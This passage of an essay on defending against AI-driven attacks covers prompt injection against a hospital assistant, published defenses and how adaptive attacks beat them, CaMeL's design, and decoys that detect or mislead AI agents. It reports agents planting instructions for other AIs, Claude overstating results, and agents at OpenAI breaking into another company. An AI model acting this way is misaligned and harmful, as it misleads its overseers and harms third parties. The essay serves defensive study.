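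Few real attackers have to stay within such a limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection, noting that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Likewise, a dishonest patient could send the hospital a photograph of someone else's skin. The theorem would still be true, but its model of what attackers can do leaves out the easiest attack.

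### Instructions hidden in data

Text doesn't even have a natural measure of distance, and attackers can usually write whatever they like. Suppose the hospital has an AI assistant that reads email and can open and send files. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as a patient's email, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. The agent in AISI's test also tried this, leaving instructions where it reasoned other AI systems might read them.

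Prompt injection resembles the flaw in Verdi's server, which treated part of a record's name as a command. Engineers can fix that kind of server by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to follow as commands.

Many defenses try to help the model do this by adding warnings to its instructions, training it to ignore commands inside documents, or using a second model to filter out suspicious text. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against prompt injection and against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The developers of most of these defenses had tested them mainly on fixed collections of known attacks and reported that the attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense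 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest they held with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, human attackers beat every defense they faced.

These defenses depend on predicting how a model will react to text, and the predictions failed when someone searched for exceptions. Phishing training has a similar problem with people.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach as passkeys. The system it describes, CaMeL, assumes that malicious text will fool the model that reads it, and limits what can happen next. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to send Dr. Lee the test result he asked for in an email.

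1. A first model sees only the nurse's request. It writes a short program: find Dr. Lee's latest email, work out which result he wants, fetch it and send it to him.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the result. This model can't open or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy that people wrote in advance, such as a rule that test results go only to the patient's own doctors.

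If the email contains hidden instructions, the second model may follow them and return the wrong name. But it can't add a step to the program, and the policy stops the software from sending a result to a stranger. The guarantee allows for any output from the second model, much as Dalrymple and colleagues allow for any output from people, so an engineer doesn't need a theory of why models follow injected instructions.

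CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI assistants, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. CaMeL's design makes some tasks difficult. If the nurse asks the assistant to follow the instructions in Dr. Lee's email, the first model can't write the program, because it never reads the email.

CaMeL was not among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so these figures are not a direct comparison. Several people worked on both papers. Most of the defenses that failed were meant to keep a model from being fooled, while CaMeL is meant to guarantee only that a fooled model can't trigger actions the policy forbids. Malicious text can still make the assistant give the nurse a false summary, or pick the wrong one of two results that Dr. Lee is allowed to see. If the policy requires Dr. Lee to approve too many actions, she may start approving them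 without reading them. The policy may also be wrong, like any specification.

### Decoys for AI agents

The simplest decoys for human intruders should work unchanged on AI agents, because the alarm doesn't depend on what set it off. We can't tell much from the range results about how well agents would avoid decoys, because the ranges AISI was using in July 2026 had no penalty for setting off alerts, and nobody responded to alerts in Zero Energy. Irregular did measure evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra was much better at attacking. If other tests show the same pattern, detection may stay useful for longer than some other defenses.

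A defender may also want to know whether an intruder is an AI. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put decoy servers on the internet with hidden text that a language model would tend to follow but a person or a simple script would not. They also timed the replies, because an agent answers an unexpected question faster than a person can. In about three months they recorded more than eight million attempts to break in and identified eight likely AI agents. AI attacks have become far more common since, so the count is mostly of historical interest. The method still shows that detection can rest on simple facts about language models.

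Decoys can mislead agents as well. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces Mantis, a system that answers an attacking agent with prompt injections, for example to keep it busy with pointless work. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of the paper's tests. Defenders might also have exploited the tendency of 2025's models to overstate their results. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so GTG-1002's operators had to check its results carefully. Planting more false passwords might have wasted even more of the operators' time, though nobody seems to have tried it on them.

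These methods rely on a one-sentence model of behavior, which is that language models often follow instructions in the text they read. A person could give a mind-free system that sentence without explaining why it is true. But it may stop being true, because AI companies are trying to make their models resist prompt injection. Every success that protects the hospital's assistant also protects an attacker's agent from Mantis. An attacker could also build an agent like CaMeL. The plain decoy machines would still work, because they don't depend on the agent following instructions in what it reads.

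Defenders can often run an AI attacker themselves, which they can't do with a human one. According to Help Net Security, AISI's work suggests that models anyone can download lag the most advanced ones by four to six months. A hospital's security supplier could run such a model a thousand times in a copy of the hospital's network and count how often it touches each decoy. That would give far better data than the Tularosa study could get from 123 people, without requiring a theory of how the model reasons. The counts might not apply to a model that the attacker has retrained, however. A system that searched long enough for the text that best misleads a particular model would also learn a good deal about how that model works, which is the sort of knowledge the restriction is meant to exclude.

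Misleading an agent can also have effects the defender doesn't intend. The agents at OpenAI had a false belief about their scorer, which nobody had planted. The belief kept them from submitting the flags they already had, as a decoy might have done, but they didn't give up. They broke into another company to get more information.
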